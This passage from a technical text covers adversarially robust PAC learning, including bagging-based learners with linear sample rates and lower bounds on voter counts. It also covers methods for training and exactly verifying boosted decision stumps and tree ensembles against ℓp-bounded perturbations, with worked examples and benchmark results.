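The size of k is a problem because the dual VC dimension, d*, can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which makes the bound on the data exponential in d. For d = 10, d* can reach 2,047, making d × d* 20,470. If the unstated constant in k were 1, the bound would require about three million examples to guarantee a robust risk of 10%. The computation is a far bigger problem than the data. With 1,000 examples and d = 10, it takes n^d = 10³⁰ runs of RERM, and the boosting step needs time and memory of order n^(d × d*).

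Montasser and colleagues asked whether the sample size's exponential dependence on d could be made linear, and suggested bagging as one improper method to try. For several years, progress came from an easier version of the problem. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) obtained a sample size linear in d by comparing the learner with the best classifier at a perturbation radius slightly larger than the adversary's. But when the perturbation sets are balls, their bound also grows with the number of input coordinates and as the two radii get closer.

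### Bagging reaches the linear rate

In August 2026, Montasser removed the exponential without any such allowance. The learner makes each voter in three steps.

1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on the draw and add the resulting classifier to the vote.

It repeats this N times, with N proportional to d* + log(1/δ), and outputs the unweighted majority vote. If some classifier in the class has no robust error, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

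robust risk ≤ C × ( d + log(1/δ) ) / n,

where C is a fixed constant. No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning, where U(x) contains only x, already needs that much data. The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of voters and no longer the number of examples.

The proof depends on the order of two operations. Write f_S for the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S. The expected robust risk of a single RERM is

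E over (X, Y) of E over S of [ sup over z in U(X) of 1[f_S(z) ≠ Y] ].

Here the adversary sees f_S and then picks z. For the classes constructed above, this quantity stays above a fixed positive number however large the sample. Exchanging the supremum and the inner expectation gives

E over (X, Y) of [ sup over z in U(X) of Pr over S ( f_S(z) ≠ Y ) ].

The adversary must now pick a single z to use against the whole population of RERMs, as it must against a vote. Montasser proves that this second quantity falls roughly like d/n. In the earlier table of three voters, the first quantity is 1 and the second is 1/3.

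**An adversary that commits in advance.** Suppose first that the adversary has to announce a fixed rule φ, which replaces each input x by one perturbation φ(x), before anyone draws the training sample. Robust learning then becomes ordinary learning. The classifiers, evaluated at φ(x) instead of x, still have VC dimension at most d, and RERM makes no errors at φ(x) on its training examples because it makes none on any of their perturbations. A theorem about ordinary learning therefore applies. It bounds the second moment of the error,

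E over (X, Y) of [ Pr over S ( f_S(φ(X)) ≠ Y )² ] ≤ c × d/n.

The square is the probability that two RERMs trained on separate samples are both wrong at the same point. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for every moment. Older bounds on the plain average error would also work, but would add a factor of log(n/d) to the result.

The inequality holds for every φ with the same constant c, so it also holds for the rule that sends each x to the perturbation that fools the largest share of RERMs (or comes arbitrarily close, if no largest share exists). The adversary can announce this rule in advance because it depends on the distribution of training samples, not on any one sample. The chance of drawing an example with a perturbation that fools at least a share θ of the RERMs is therefore at most c × d/(θ²n). The argument would fail for a single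 classifier, because the worst perturbation would depend on that classifier and so on the sample that produced it.

**Leaving one example out.** So far each RERM has had a fresh sample, but a real learner has only one sample. Montasser therefore applies the same result to the uniform distribution over n given examples, where drawing a sample means resampling with replacement. A resample of size n − 1 misses a particular example with a probability of at least 1/e, or 37%. If the vote of the RERMs that missed the example is wrong at some perturbation of it, at least half of them are wrong there, and so are at least 18% of all RERMs. By the previous step, the number of examples for which this can happen is at most a constant times d, however large n is. A new test example is statistically no different from a left-out one, so the expected robust risk of the bagged vote is at most a constant times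 d/n.

A bound that holds on average still allows the vote to do badly on occasional samples. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Montasser uses suffix averaging, a technique from ordinary learning. The method forms a bagged vote from the first t examples for every t between n/4 and n − 1, then averages these votes. Example t + 1 is a fair test of the vote formed from the first t, and with so many tests the averaged vote is unlikely to do badly. The proof also shows that if the averaged vote has a margin of 1/2 or less at some perturbation, at least a seventh of the individual votes have a margin of 3/4 or less there, and such votes are rare.

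**Choosing finitely many voters.** The averaged vote includes every possible resample (10²⁰⁰ when t = 100), so the algorithm draws N of them at random. Because the adversary may move to any input, the sampled vote must be close to the full vote at every input simultaneously. Taking N proportional to d* + log(1/δ) keeps the two margins within 1/4 of each other everywhere, so a margin above 1/2 in the full vote stays above 1/4 in the sampled vote.

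### Why a few voters may not be enough

In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three classifiers is enough to achieve the best possible rate. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove this for classifiers trained on three equal blocks of the data, each making no errors on its own block. They argue that the vote can be wrong only where two of the three classifiers are wrong, and that two independently trained classifiers are rarely wrong at the same point. This argument is weaker against an adversary, who can inspect the three trained classifiers and search the whole perturbation set for a point where two of them fail.

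Montasser shows that the number of voters must grow with d*. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which a learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls to RERM has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds for any way of combining the returned classifiers, including voting.

The construction gives each input a default label and a list of at most 2^d − 1 exceptions, which are the classifiers that give the opposite label. When d = 1, each input has at most one exception, and d* is 3. Suppose the learner makes two calls and receives f₁ and f₂. Consider an input u with default label + and exception f₁, and an input v with default label − and exception f₂.

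| Classifier | Answer at u | Answer at v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | − | − |
| f₂ | + | + |
| Every other classifier, including the robust one | + | − |

f₁ and f₂ each give the same answer at u as at v, so the learner cannot tell from them which point should be + and which −. More examples do not help, because the inputs come in many blocks with independently shuffled names, and most blocks never occur in the training data. The adversary can submit u when the true label is + and v when it is −, and the learner is then wrong about half the time. A third call that returned f₃ would resolve the tie, because the majority of f₁, f₂ and f₃ is correctly + at u and − at v.

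For general d, the learner can receive up to 2^(d+1) − 2 classifiers, which is the most that two exception lists of at most 2^d − 1 classifiers each can hold. The class also contains so many classifiers that the perfectly robust one is almost certainly not among those returned.

With d = 10, there are therefore classes for which 2,046 calls to RERM can fail, and Montasser's learner needs a constant multiple of 2,047. These are worst cases. For halfspaces, the linear classifiers that label one side of a flat boundary + and the other −, d* equals d, so with d = 10 the number of voters is a constant multiple of 10. For networks of threshold units, d* is at most polynomial in d. The lower bound also assumes that the learner can access the class only through calls to RERM. A learner with direct access to the class might need fewer.

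### A shorter proof and a better rate with noise

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) independently proves the same linear rate. Its method, binomial bagging, trains each voter on a random subset that keeps each example with probability 1/2. In the exact form of the method, the vote includes the RERM trained on each possible subset.

If one leaves out each example in turn, the vote formed from the others makes a robust error on at most 60d of the examples. The proof is by counting. Suppose the vote fails on q examples, each with a perturbation at which the vote is wrong. For each failed example, at least half of the subsets that omit it, and so at least a quarter of all subsets, give a classifier that is wrong at its perturbation. The classifiers are therefore wrong on at least q/4 of these perturbations on average, and at least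 one in sixteen is wrong on q/5 or more. But a classifier can be wrong only on examples that its subset omits, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit any given q/5 examples. The classifiers that are wrong on q/5 or more must therefore produce at least 2^(q/5)/16 different patterns of errors. A class of VC dimension d has at most about (eq/d)^d patterns on q points, which is too few once q exceeds 60d.

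Unlike Montasser's theorem, this gives an explicit number. The expected robust risk of the exact vote is at most 60d/n, up to a difference of one training example. For d = 10, about 6,000 examples guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 10%.

Both results so far assume that some classifier in the class has no robust error. Real data seldom allow this, and the aim is then to come close to R*, the lowest robust risk in the class. For this case Montasser uses the boosted vote of bagged votes described earlier, which takes d* × (log n + log(1/δ)) calls to RERM, up to a constant. The resulting vote has a robust risk of at most

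R* + C × √( (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Because of the square root, the learner needs about four times as many examples to halve the gap to R*, whereas in the noise-free case twice as many would halve the whole risk. The log² n factor comes from the boosting and the compression argument used with it.

Hanneke and Shaeiri remove this factor by doing without boosting. With noisy labels, a fixed cut-off at half of the votes discards useful information about how close each decision was. They therefore keep the share of voters that answer 1, averaged over votes formed from different amounts of data, and use the last third of the sample to choose the cut-off with the fewest worst-case errors. Their bound is

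R* + C × [ √( R* × (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n ].

When R* is 0, the square root disappears and the linear rate returns, and noise has only a small effect when R* is small. The classifier is no longer strictly a majority vote, because the chosen cut-off may differ from one half.

The table compares the learners in the noise-free case and leaves out constant factors.

| Learner | Examples for robust risk ρ | Runs of RERM |
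|---|---|---|
| Single RERM | No number is enough for some classes | 1 |
| Boosting and compression (Montasser and colleagues) | d × d*/ρ, times a logarithm, plus log(1/δ)/ρ | n^d |
| Bagging (Montasser) | (d + log(1/δ))/ρ | d* + log(1/δ) |
| Binomial bagging, with randomly chosen subsets (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | (d + log(1/δ))/ρ | n × (d* + log(n/δ)) |

Hanneke and Shaeiri's conclusion that robustness requires no extra data applies to the worst case over all data distributions. On a particular distribution, robustness can require much more data. Montasser and colleagues cite a case with two Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy requires at least about √p / log p. The two results are compatible because the VC dimension of linear classifiers also grows with p, so the worst-case bound already allows for that much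 data.

The amount of data needed can also be far below the bound. Suppose that the class contains every possible classifier, so d is infinite, and that the adversary may replace any input with any other. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust. If one of the two constant classifiers is perfect, a single training example is enough to identify it.

### Exact training, constants and single inputs

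All these learners call an exact RERM, which adversarial training of neural networks only approximates. The proofs need an exact one because each voter must be right on every perturbation of every example it trained on, so that it can err only on examples it did not train on. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness on new data. If a class has an efficient exact RERM, Montasser's theorem turns it into an efficient robust learner, provided d* is not too large.

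The constants are another obstacle. Montasser's final constant is 448 times another constant that the proof does not specify. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's three-voter theorem is 10 million. For d = 10 and 95% confidence, their bound falls below 100% error only after about 130 million examples, although the true requirement is probably much smaller. Even the bound of 60d/n is informative only when n is more than 60 times d. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so d would have to be below about 830. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 often have millions. For such networks, these theorems explain why voting can help but do not predict robust accuracy.

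Certifying the vote on a particular photograph requires checking that no allowed perturbation of that photograph changes the majority. A bound on the robust risk, even an informative one, does not establish this for any single input.

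## Training boosted stumps and trees on their exact worst case

Checking every allowed perturbation of an input is hard for most votes but easy for a vote of decision stumps. A decision stump is a tree with a single split. It outputs one number if a particular feature of the input is below a threshold and another number otherwise. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) showed how to compute the exact worst case of such a vote under an ℓ∞ perturbation, and how to train on that worst case directly.

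### One feature at a time

Their basic setting has two labels, +1 and −1. A stump that reads feature j outputs

f(x) = l + r · [xⱼ ≥ b],

where b is the threshold, l is the output below it and r is the jump at the threshold. The ensemble adds up the outputs of its T stumps to get a score F(x), and predicts the sign of that score. A stump whose two outputs are +w and −w is simply a voter with weight w. Other stumps can vote more heavily for one label than for the other.

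With correct label y, the ensemble is right at x if y·F(x) is positive, and robust at x if y·F(z) is positive for every z in the ball. In an ℓ∞ ball, the adversary can move each feature by up to ε whatever it does to the others, and each stump reads only one feature. The minimum therefore splits into a separate problem for each feature k:

min over z of y·F(z) = Σ over k of [ min over |zₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε of the total of y·f(z) for stumps that read feature k ].

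The two sides are equal because the worst values of the features can all occur in the same perturbed input. The equality would fail in the ℓ2 norm, where a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others.

The total for one feature is a step function that changes only at the stumps' thresholds. The algorithm sorts the thresholds between xₖ − ε and xₖ + ε, starts with the total at xₖ − ε, adds the jump at each threshold in order, and keeps the lowest total. Sorting is the slowest part, so the calculation takes O(T log T) time per input.

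Take three stumps:

- f₁ = −1 + 2·[x₁ ≥ 0.3]
- f₂ = 0.5 − 1·[x₁ ≥ 0.6]
- f₃ = −0.8 + 1.6·[x₂ ≥ 0.2]

The three voters have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.8. At the point (0.5, 0.5), with correct label +1, all three are right and the score is 2.3. If ε is 0.25, each feature can take any value from 0.25 to 0.75. Feature x₂ cannot fall below 0.2, so f₃ stays at 0.8. Feature x₁ can cross both of its thresholds.

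| Value of x₁ | f₁ | f₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to just under 0.3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 to just under 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The lowest total for x₁ is −0.5, so the lowest score is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. This is positive, which certifies the point. Dividing by the total weight of 2.3 gives a robust margin of 0.13.

A cruder method adds up each stump's own minimum, which gives −1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = −0.7 and certifies nothing. This sum is too low because it requires x₁ to be below 0.3 and at least 0.6 at the same time. As in the earlier table of three voters, f₁ and f₂ fail at different perturbations, and the adversary can apply only one.

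If ε is 0.35, x₂ can fall to 0.15 and f₃ can drop to −0.8. The lowest score is then −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, at the input (0.25, 0.15), so the adversary can flip the prediction.

The same calculation gives the exact radius at which the prediction becomes vulnerable. The worst score can change only when the ball reaches another threshold, and here the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 away. As the radius passes these distances, the worst score falls from 2.3 to 1.3, then 0.3, then −1.3. The point is therefore robust up to a radius of 0.3.

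### Putting the worst case into the training loss

AdaBoost can be understood as minimising the exponential loss, e^(−y·F(x)), summed over the training examples. Andriushchenko and Hein replace y·F(x) with its minimum over the ball of allowed perturbations. Because the loss falls as y·F(x) rises, this gives the largest loss that any of them can cause.

Training on the worst case also changes each example's weight. In ordinary boosting, the point above has weight e^(−2.3), or 0.10, because the ensemble classifies it correctly by a comfortable margin. Its worst-case weight is e^(−0.3), or 0.74, at ε = 0.25 and e^(1.3), or 3.67, at ε = 0.35. An example that the ensemble classifies correctly but an adversary can flip therefore still strongly influences the next stump.

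Suppose the next stump reads feature j and has threshold b. The minima for the other features stay the same. For feature j, the adversary can keep the value below b or put it at or above b. Let m₁ and m₂ be the lowest totals of the existing stumps on these two sides. If the adversary can reach both sides, the new minimum for the feature is

min( m₁ + y·l, m₂ + y·(l + r) ).

For example, add the stump 0.4 − 0.8·[x₁ ≥ 0.6] to the three above, with ε = 0.25. Since m₁ is −0.5 and m₂ is 0.5, the new minimum for x₁ is −0.1, the smaller of −0.5 + 0.4 and 0.5 − 0.4. The ensemble's worst score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the new stump does not count as a robust weak learner on this example, because it is wrong whenever x₁ is 0.6 or more. Exact training can use such a stump because, like margin boosting, it requires the adversary to use one perturbation against all the voters.

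For a fixed threshold, finding the best l and r is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. At any one perturbation the score is linear in l and r, which makes the exponential loss convex in them, and the worst-case loss is convex because it is the maximum of these losses over all perturbations. The algorithm alternates between optimizing l and optimizing r. For a given r, the best l is half the logarithm of a ratio between the weights of the positive and negative examples, much like the formula for α in AdaBoost. For a given l, the algorithm finds the best r by repeatedly halving an interval. The implementation also caps the size of the outputs, because otherwise the best output would be infinite on any side of a threshold where all the examples have the same label.

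To choose the threshold, the algorithm tries values just outside each training example's interval, at xⱼ − ε and xⱼ + ε. If several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, it takes the middle of the range. It repeats the search for every feature and adds the best stump. With n training examples, one round takes O(n² T log T) time per feature. One of the experiments uses 11,876 images, so n² is about 140 million.

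The loss is exact for a given ensemble, but the procedure is greedy. It adds one stump at a time and never revises earlier ones, so it may not find the most robust set of stumps.

### A tree-by-tree bound and pruning

A tree with several splits usually reads several features, so the minimum no longer separates by feature, and finding it exactly for an ensemble of trees is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore return to the cruder method. For each tree, they take the worst value among the leaves that inputs in the ball can reach, then add these values across trees. A positive sum is a certificate, but a negative sum, like the −0.7 above, is inconclusive. The time per tree is proportional to its number of leaves.

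This bound also simplifies training. For each example, the algorithm keeps only a running total of the worst leaf values so far, and each new tree adds its own worst value to that total. It builds each tree one split at a time. If an example lies within ε of a threshold, it counts on both sides of the split, because the adversary can send it either way.

Because splits are chosen separately, a split that helps within its own branch may not reduce the loss of the whole tree. Unlike in an ordinary tree, one example can reach leaves in several branches, and its loss depends on the worst of them. After growing a tree, the algorithm therefore prunes it from the leaves upwards, checking each split against the bound for the whole tree, so that each new tree lowers the bound on the training loss. Pruning may leave only the root split, but even that stump is guaranteed to lower the bound.

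The drawback of this kind of training is that it rewards trees for being individually robust, as the conditions of Abernethy and colleagues do, but not for failing at different perturbations from one another.

For more than two labels, the method trains a separate ensemble for each label against all the others. It certifies an input by checking that the correct label's score stays above every other label's score throughout the ball.

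### Robust error on tables and images

Andriushchenko and Hein tested binary classifiers on eight datasets, with all features scaled between 0 and 1. They set aside 20% of the training data to choose the number of stumps or trees. The table shows ordinary test error followed by robust test error. The trees are up to four splits deep, and the robust stumps are those trained on the exact loss. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits.

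| Dataset | ε | Ordinary stumps | Robust stumps | Ordinary trees | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9% / 98.5% | 5.1% / 10.9% | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7% / 54.5% | 27.3% / 31.8% | 22.7% / 55.2% | 27.3% / 35.7% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 1.7% / 99.9% | 3.0% / 9.2% | 0.4% / 89.6% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| Sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4% / 100% | 5.7% / 10.8% | 1.7% / 99.8% | 3.6% / 8.0% |
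| Speed signs, 30 against 70 | 8/255 | 11.3% / 53.7% | 12.9% / 27.6% | 14.2% / 31.4% | 13.8% / 20.9% |

Robust training usually raises the ordinary error by a few percentage points and lowers the robust error by far more. Some of the datasets are small, though. The breast cancer test set has 137 examples, so a robust error of 10.9% means 15 misclassified examples under attack. The robust ensemble chosen for the digits 2 and 6 has 83 stumps, but the one for breast cancer has only two and the one for diabetes has one, so voting contributes little or nothing to the gain on those two datasets.

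Exact checking of the 83 stumps on all 1,990 test images of the digits 2 and 6 took 48 milliseconds, compared with 14.5 seconds for a general-purpose solver.

Training stumps on the cruder stump-by-stump bound worked about as well as training on the exact loss. Robust error on the digits 2 and 6 was 9.1% with the bound and 9.2% with the exact loss, and training with the bound took about a quarter of the time on average. The learned thresholds may explain the similar accuracy. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, and robust trees for these digits put almost all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. With ε = 0.3, a pixel at 0 or 1 can hardly ever cross such a threshold. Most splits therefore give the same answer under every allowed perturbation, so the bound is close to the exact worst case. Ordinary trees put many of their thresholds close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change is enough to cross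 them.

With all ten digits, trees of depth up to 30 had a robust error of 12.46% at ε = 0.3 and an ordinary error of 2.68%. An exact solver took 5.5 days to compute the robust error, while the tree-by-tree bound took 4.6 seconds to guarantee that it was at most 15.8%. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, the certified robust error was 74.69% and the ordinary error was 58.46%.

Andriushchenko and Hein compared these figures with those of certified neural networks from 2018 and 2019. The best network had a certified robust error of 8.05% on MNIST and 67.96% on CIFAR-10, while several others did worse than the trees. The ranking is now out of date, but because trees that split on individual pixels are poor image classifiers, it showed how much accuracy networks of the time lost in becoming certifiable. Andriushchenko and Hein recommend their method mainly for tabular data. They point out that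 shifting the traffic signs by a few pixels would ruin their classifiers' accuracy, and an ℓ∞ certificate at a small radius does not cover such a shift.

### Why adding attack examples works less well

Andriushchenko and Hein also tried adversarial training, in which they trained each new tree on equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. For the digits 2 and 6, the resulting trees had a robust error of 15.1%, compared with 3.8% for trees trained on the bound.

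Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest a reason why adversarial training is less effective for boosted ensembles than for neural networks. A neural network adjusts all its weights each time it sees new adversarial examples. Boosting leaves earlier trees unchanged, so only the later trees learn from examples that the attack finds late in training, and the vulnerable early trees still vote.

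*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) still hardens tree ensembles for detecting phishing and network intrusions by adding attacked copies equal to 25% of the training set and retraining from scratch. This exposes every tree to the attacked copies, but they cover only the perturbations that one attack found.

### Cheaper training for robust trees

Chen and colleagues had already proposed a faster method, which makes each split robust separately. In their example with ten points, one split classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an adversary can cause every one to be misclassified. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but it is the better choice for a robust tree because it still classifies those seven correctly under every allowed perturbation.

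A split's worst-case score depends on every way the adversary could move the examples within ε of the threshold, and 30 such examples allow over a billion combinations. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four: the examples all stay where they are, all move left, all move right, or all switch sides. They use the worst of the four scores, which takes constant time per threshold but can miss the true worst case.

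The heuristic still helped a lot. On MNIST, the average ℓ∞ change that an attack needed to fool a 200-tree ensemble rose from 0.072 to 0.373, while accuracy stayed at 98.0%. An average above 0.3 does not mean that most inputs are safe at 0.3, and attacks can miss smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Hein used an exact solver to check an MNIST ensemble supplied by Chen and colleagues, and found a robust error of 31.2% at 0.3, compared with 12.46% for their own trees. Andriushchenko and Hein's trees were much deeper, which may explain part of the gap. At equal depth, their trees had lower robust error on all eight binary datasets, although the heuristic gave slightly more robust stumps on the diabetes dataset.

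*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) replaced the four cases with a formula in an algorithm called GROOT. GROOT scores a split by its Gini impurity, which is 0 if each side contains only one label and 0.5 if both sides are evenly mixed. Suppose a split puts 6 benign and 1 malicious example on the left, and 4 benign and 9 malicious on the right. The impurity is 0.36, so the split looks useful. But if 6 of the malicious examples on the right are within reach of the threshold, the adversary can move 5 of them to the left. Both sides are then evenly mixed, and the split is worthless. GROOT calculates the number 5 directly instead of trying the possibilities one by one.

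Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth four on 14 datasets, at ε = 0.1. Average accuracy under the worst perturbation was 56% for ordinary trees, 75% for Chen and colleagues' heuristic and 77% for GROOT. TREANT, an earlier algorithm that minimises the worst-case loss with an iterative solver, also reached 77% but took about a hundred times as long as GROOT. GROOT also lets users set a different limit for each feature, or allow perturbations to only one class, which suits spam filtering because only spammers want to evade the filter.

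A better search may improve shallow trees very little. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer used general-purpose solvers to look for the best possible tree and found that existing heuristics were already close to optimal. *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests* (2024) describes another approach, in which populations of trees and perturbations evolve against each other.

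Scoring each split separately has a more serious weakness in larger trees. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, prove that the Gini-based methods minimise a lower bound on the worst-case squared loss. These methods assign each example to a single leaf, whereas a real adversary can choose the worst leaf within reach. Reducing the lower bound does not necessarily reduce the loss, and on some datasets the worst-case training error rose as the trees grew.

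Guo and colleagues' algorithm counts worst-case errors over the whole tree. For each example, it records whether the adversary can already reach a wrong leaf elsewhere, in which case no split at the current leaf can prevent the error. It accepts a split only if the total number of worst-case errors falls. As the threshold moves along a feature, an example with value x can change the count only at x − ε, x and x + ε, so the algorithm can update the count instead of recalculating it. For n examples, the time per split and feature grows like n log n, compared with n² for Andriushchenko and Hein's method.

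Their boosting method, PRAdaBoost, is AdaBoost with these trees as voters and worst-case errors in place of ordinary ones. If the voters meet the one-vs-all condition from the theory of robust boosting, the robust training error falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

On 18 datasets, PRAdaBoost averaged 79.2% robust accuracy, compared with 74.9% for random forests of GROOT trees. A random forest is a bagged vote of trees, with a random choice of features at each split. Andriushchenko and Hein's method did not finish within 12 hours on three of the datasets, all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. On the other 15, PRAdaBoost was significantly better than their method on six, significantly worse on two and about equal on seven, and it ran about ten times as fast.

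Boosting raised average robust accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points over a single tree from Guo and colleagues' algorithm, which averaged 78.0%. The gain was larger on some image tasks, such as distinguishing the digits 2 and 6, where robust accuracy rose from 89.5% to 94.4%. The training bound may partly explain the small average gain, since it does not account for the benefit of voters that fail at different perturbations.

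In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight methods on six datasets, tuning each for both ordinary and robust accuracy. They set each dataset's radius according to how vulnerable an ordinary random forest was, which gave values from 0.00015 to 0.06. The table shows median robust accuracy and the time to train the final model on one processor core, for four of the methods and four of the datasets.

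| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Forest with Chen and colleagues' heuristic | GROOT forest | Boosting of Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 10%, 0.3 s | 73%, 2.2 s | 76%, 2.5 s | 78%, 2,823 s |
| Malware | 41%, 0.6 s | 57%, 4.1 s | 58%, 3.2 s | 60%, 442 s |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 83%, 0.2 s | 88%, 0.3 s | 92%, 0.5 s | 90%, 36 s |
| German credit | 70%, 0.04 s | 71%, 0.2 s | 69%, 0.6 s | 72%, 15 s |

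GROOT forests and the 2019 boosting method were the most robust overall. The boosting method led by two or three percentage points on three of these datasets, but took about 25 to 1,100 times as long to train as a GROOT forest. The larger datasets had only 10,000 examples, and because the boosting method's training time grows with the square of the number of examples, it would be prohibitive on a table with millions of rows. PRAdaBoost, which was designed to avoid this quadratic growth, was not among the eight methods.

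Careful tuning also made some ordinary forests nearly as robust as the specialised ones, for example on the credit data. High robust accuracy can come from a trivial classifier that always predicts the most common label, since no perturbation changes its prediction. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted trees came close to doing this on the fraud data.

Tuning a model for robustness requires verifying every candidate as well as training it. With an exact solver, GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while models from the 2019 boosting method took about a tenth of their training time to verify. In most cases, the boosted models still took longer overall because they were slower to train.

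## Checking whether a tree ensemble can be fooled

Exact verification of a forest is slow because one cannot use the method Andriushchenko and Hein used for stumps, which checks each feature separately. Each leaf of a tree with several splits sets conditions on several features, and the values needed to reach the worst leaf of one tree may rule out the worst leaf of another.

### Leaves that exclude one another

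Two small trees, A and B, illustrate the problem. Their outputs add up to a score, and the ensemble predicts its sign.

| Leaf | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | x₁ < 0.4 and x₂ < 0.5 | −1 |
| A2 | x₁ < 0.4 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A3 | 0.4 ≤ x₁ < 0.9 | 2 |
| A4 | x₁ ≥ 0.9 | −4 |
| B1 | x₁ < 0.6 and x₂ ≥ 0.6 | −1 |
| B2 | x₁ ≥ 0.6 and x₂ ≥ 0.6 | 1 |
| B3 | x₂ < 0.6 | 1.5 |

The input (0.5, 0.5), with correct label +1, reaches A3 and B3 and has a score of 3.5. If ε is 0.2, both features can range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the adversary can reach every leaf except A4. The tree-by-tree bound adds each tree's lowest reachable output, −1 and −1, to get −2, which is too low to certify the input. But A1 requires x₂ < 0.5 and B1 requires x₂ ≥ 0.6, so no input reaches both.

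An exact check must account for which leaves can occur together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have about 10¹²⁰ combinations.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that checking whether a tree ensemble can be fooled is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x₀ is true, or x₁ is false, or x₂ is true". Each clause becomes a tree with three splits. The leaf where all three conditions fail outputs minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf outputs 1. The ensemble's score is the sum of these outputs. With 13 clauses, one false clause contributes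 −13 and the other twelve contribute at most 12, so the score is positive only if every clause holds. Finding any input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem, which means the check is hard even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

### How the norm changes the difficulty

In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out which cases are easy to check. Their analysis includes the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many features the adversary changes.

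| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 | ℓp with 0 < p < ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
| Vote of stumps | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Vote of trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A single tree is easy to check because one only has to find the leaf with a wrong label whose region is nearest to the input. For an ensemble of stumps, the difficulty depends on how the adversary's budget limits changes to the input. Suppose three stumps read different features, and the correct label leads their vote by 5.5. Crossing their thresholds requires changes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which lower the lead by 5, 3 and 3 respectively.

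Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the adversary can cross all three thresholds because the limit applies to each feature separately. Under an ℓ0 limit of one feature, it can lower the lead by at most 5, which is not enough to flip the vote. Under an ℓ1 limit of 0.45, it cannot cross all three. Crossing the first threshold gives the largest drop, both in total and per unit of change, but leaves too little of the limit to cross another. Crossing the other two uses 0.4 and lowers the lead by 6, which flips the vote.

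This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is NP-complete. Wang and colleagues round distances to a grid in the adversary's favour, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time. Because of the rounding, the check may fail to certify some robust inputs, but it never certifies a vulnerable one.

### The mixed-integer program

For ensembles of trees, Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search for the smallest successful perturbation into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for it. The program has three kinds of variable:

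- one variable for each distinct test in the ensemble, such as x₁ < 0.4, equal to 1 if the perturbed input passes the test and 0 if not;
- one variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the perturbed input reaches that leaf and 0 if not;
- for the ℓ∞ norm, one variable for the size of the largest change to any feature.

The constraints make these variables describe a possible input. An input that passes x₁ < 0.4 must also pass x₁ < 0.6, so the variable for the lower threshold cannot exceed the one for the higher threshold. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. A leaf variable can be 1 only if the tests on the path to that leaf have the right values. A final constraint requires a wrong answer, which for the two trees above is

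−A1 + 2.5·A2 + 2·A3 − 4·A4 − B1 + B2 + 1.5·B3 ≤ 0.

The solver minimizes the distance from the original input. For a given set of test results, the smallest change moves each feature just past the nearest threshold it has to cross, so the solver needs to consider only a finite list of distances. Here the minimum distance is 0.4, because raising x₁ to 0.9 reaches A4 and lowers the score to −2.5.

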